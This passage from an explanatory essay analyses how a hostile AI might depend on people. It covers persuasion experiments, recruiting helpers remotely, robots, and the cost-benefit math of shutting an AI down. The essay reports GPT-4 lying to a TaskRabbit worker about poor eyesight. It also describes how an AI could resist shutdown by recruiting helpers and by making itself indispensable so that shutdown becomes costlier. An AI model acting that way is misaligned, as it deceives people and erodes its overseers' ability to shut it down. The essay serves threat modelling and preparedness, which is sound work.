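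The AI also persuaded people to donate more money. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

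This weakens Lee's argument but doesn't refute it. The persuaders were all strangers to the participants, so the results don't show how an AI would do against a trusted friend or colleague, or against anyone in person. Giving away a few pence is also different from hiding a server from the police. Among participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. An AI that needed a loyal helper for a year would have to keep talking to them, although that would take it very little effort.

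The AI also wouldn't need to convince most people. If one person in 10,000 agreed to help, contacting a million would bring in 100 helpers, though some of the others would report it. The study measured average changes in opinion, which reveal little about such rare people.

Many helpers don't need persuading, because they work for pay. In 2023 OpenAI published a test in which GPT-4 got a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight. The researchers had operated the website for it, so the test mostly covered what GPT-4 would write.

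Agents have since hired people more directly. The AI shopkeeper Luna has human employees, though Andon Labs set up its business. RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can book people for physical tasks, opened in February 2026. A Wired reporter who offered his services there found little beyond publicity stunts for AI start-ups. There is still little evidence that agents can get people to do substantial physical work without another human arranging it.

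Crimes organized by humans are better evidence that recruiting from a distance can work. In March 2024, men burned down part of a London warehouse that held aid for Ukraine. The Russian mercenary group Wagner had recruited their leader over the messaging app Telegram, and he recruited the others. An AI could send the same kind of messages. But the police caught the men and found much of the evidence on their phones, so helpers like these can also expose whoever hired them.

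### Machines and robots

An agent could also act through machines that are already online. Companies are making this easier. Anthropic, for example, is previewing a shared standard that lets AI agents operate physical devices safely, starting with research laboratories and advanced manufacturers. With such a connection, an agent can run a machine but usually can't unpack its supplies or repair it.

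General-purpose robots would fill that gap, but they seem well behind AI software. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024. Most repeat a narrow set of movements in a place that people have arranged for them. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home, and planned to have its staff steer the robot remotely through chores it hadn't learned. The journalist Joanna Stern watched a Neo controlled by a person take about five minutes to load three items into a dishwasher.

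Robots have probably improved since then, perhaps by a lot. But a robot that can load a dishwasher still can't replace a pump in a power station it has never seen. People can also control robots remotely, so a robot's hardware may be ready before its own software is. A capable AI that could take the human operator's place could use every such robot at once.

### When the advantage would end

The share of jobs that machines can do is a poor measure of how much an AI still needs people, because a single missing supply can be fatal. Suppose everyone stopped helping an AI on the same day. It would survive only if, for each thing it needs, it could replace the people who provide it before its stock ran out.

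By the rough estimates given earlier, an AI would have a day or two to take over its fuel supply, months to arrange repairs, and years to learn to make chips. If it could replace 95% of human jobs but couldn't refuel its generators, it would shut down within days. But an AI whose robots could run a power station and a data centre would have years to work on everything else it needed. Because it wouldn't need to grow food or make films, people could lose the advantage of physical access long before machines could do every job.

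An AI that could survive without human help might still not survive an attack, since people could bomb its data centre. But people would almost certainly not all stop helping at once, and an AI that kept the cooperation of one government or a few large companies could manage with far less automation.

People may also lose the freedom to use their advantage while they still have it. Suppose p is the probability that a threat is real, H the harm a shutdown would prevent, and C the harm it would cause. A shutdown is justified if pH is greater than C. If C is 1% of H, a suspicion of just over 1% is enough. If the economy has come to depend on the system and C is 40% of H, people need to be more than 40% sure. Early warnings are rarely that clear, and an AI that behaved well and made itself useful would both lower p and raise C.

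The pauses of 2026 didn't test this, because they mainly affected research and unreleased models. OpenAI kept working on customer-facing products throughout the August pause. A better comparison may be Britain's removal of Huawei equipment from its 5G mobile networks. In July 2020, the government judged the Chinese company's equipment a security risk and decided to remove it. Phone companies had until the end of 2027, because removing the equipment faster would have cost more and risked cutting off customers.

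Seven years would be far too slow against a hostile AI, but people would presumably move faster if they thought their lives were at stake. They could also keep C low by having a model from another company ready to take over, though that wouldn't help if both models had the same fault. The surest protection is probably to keep practising running hospitals, power grids and water systems without AI, but that costs money every year and looks wasteful until it is needed.
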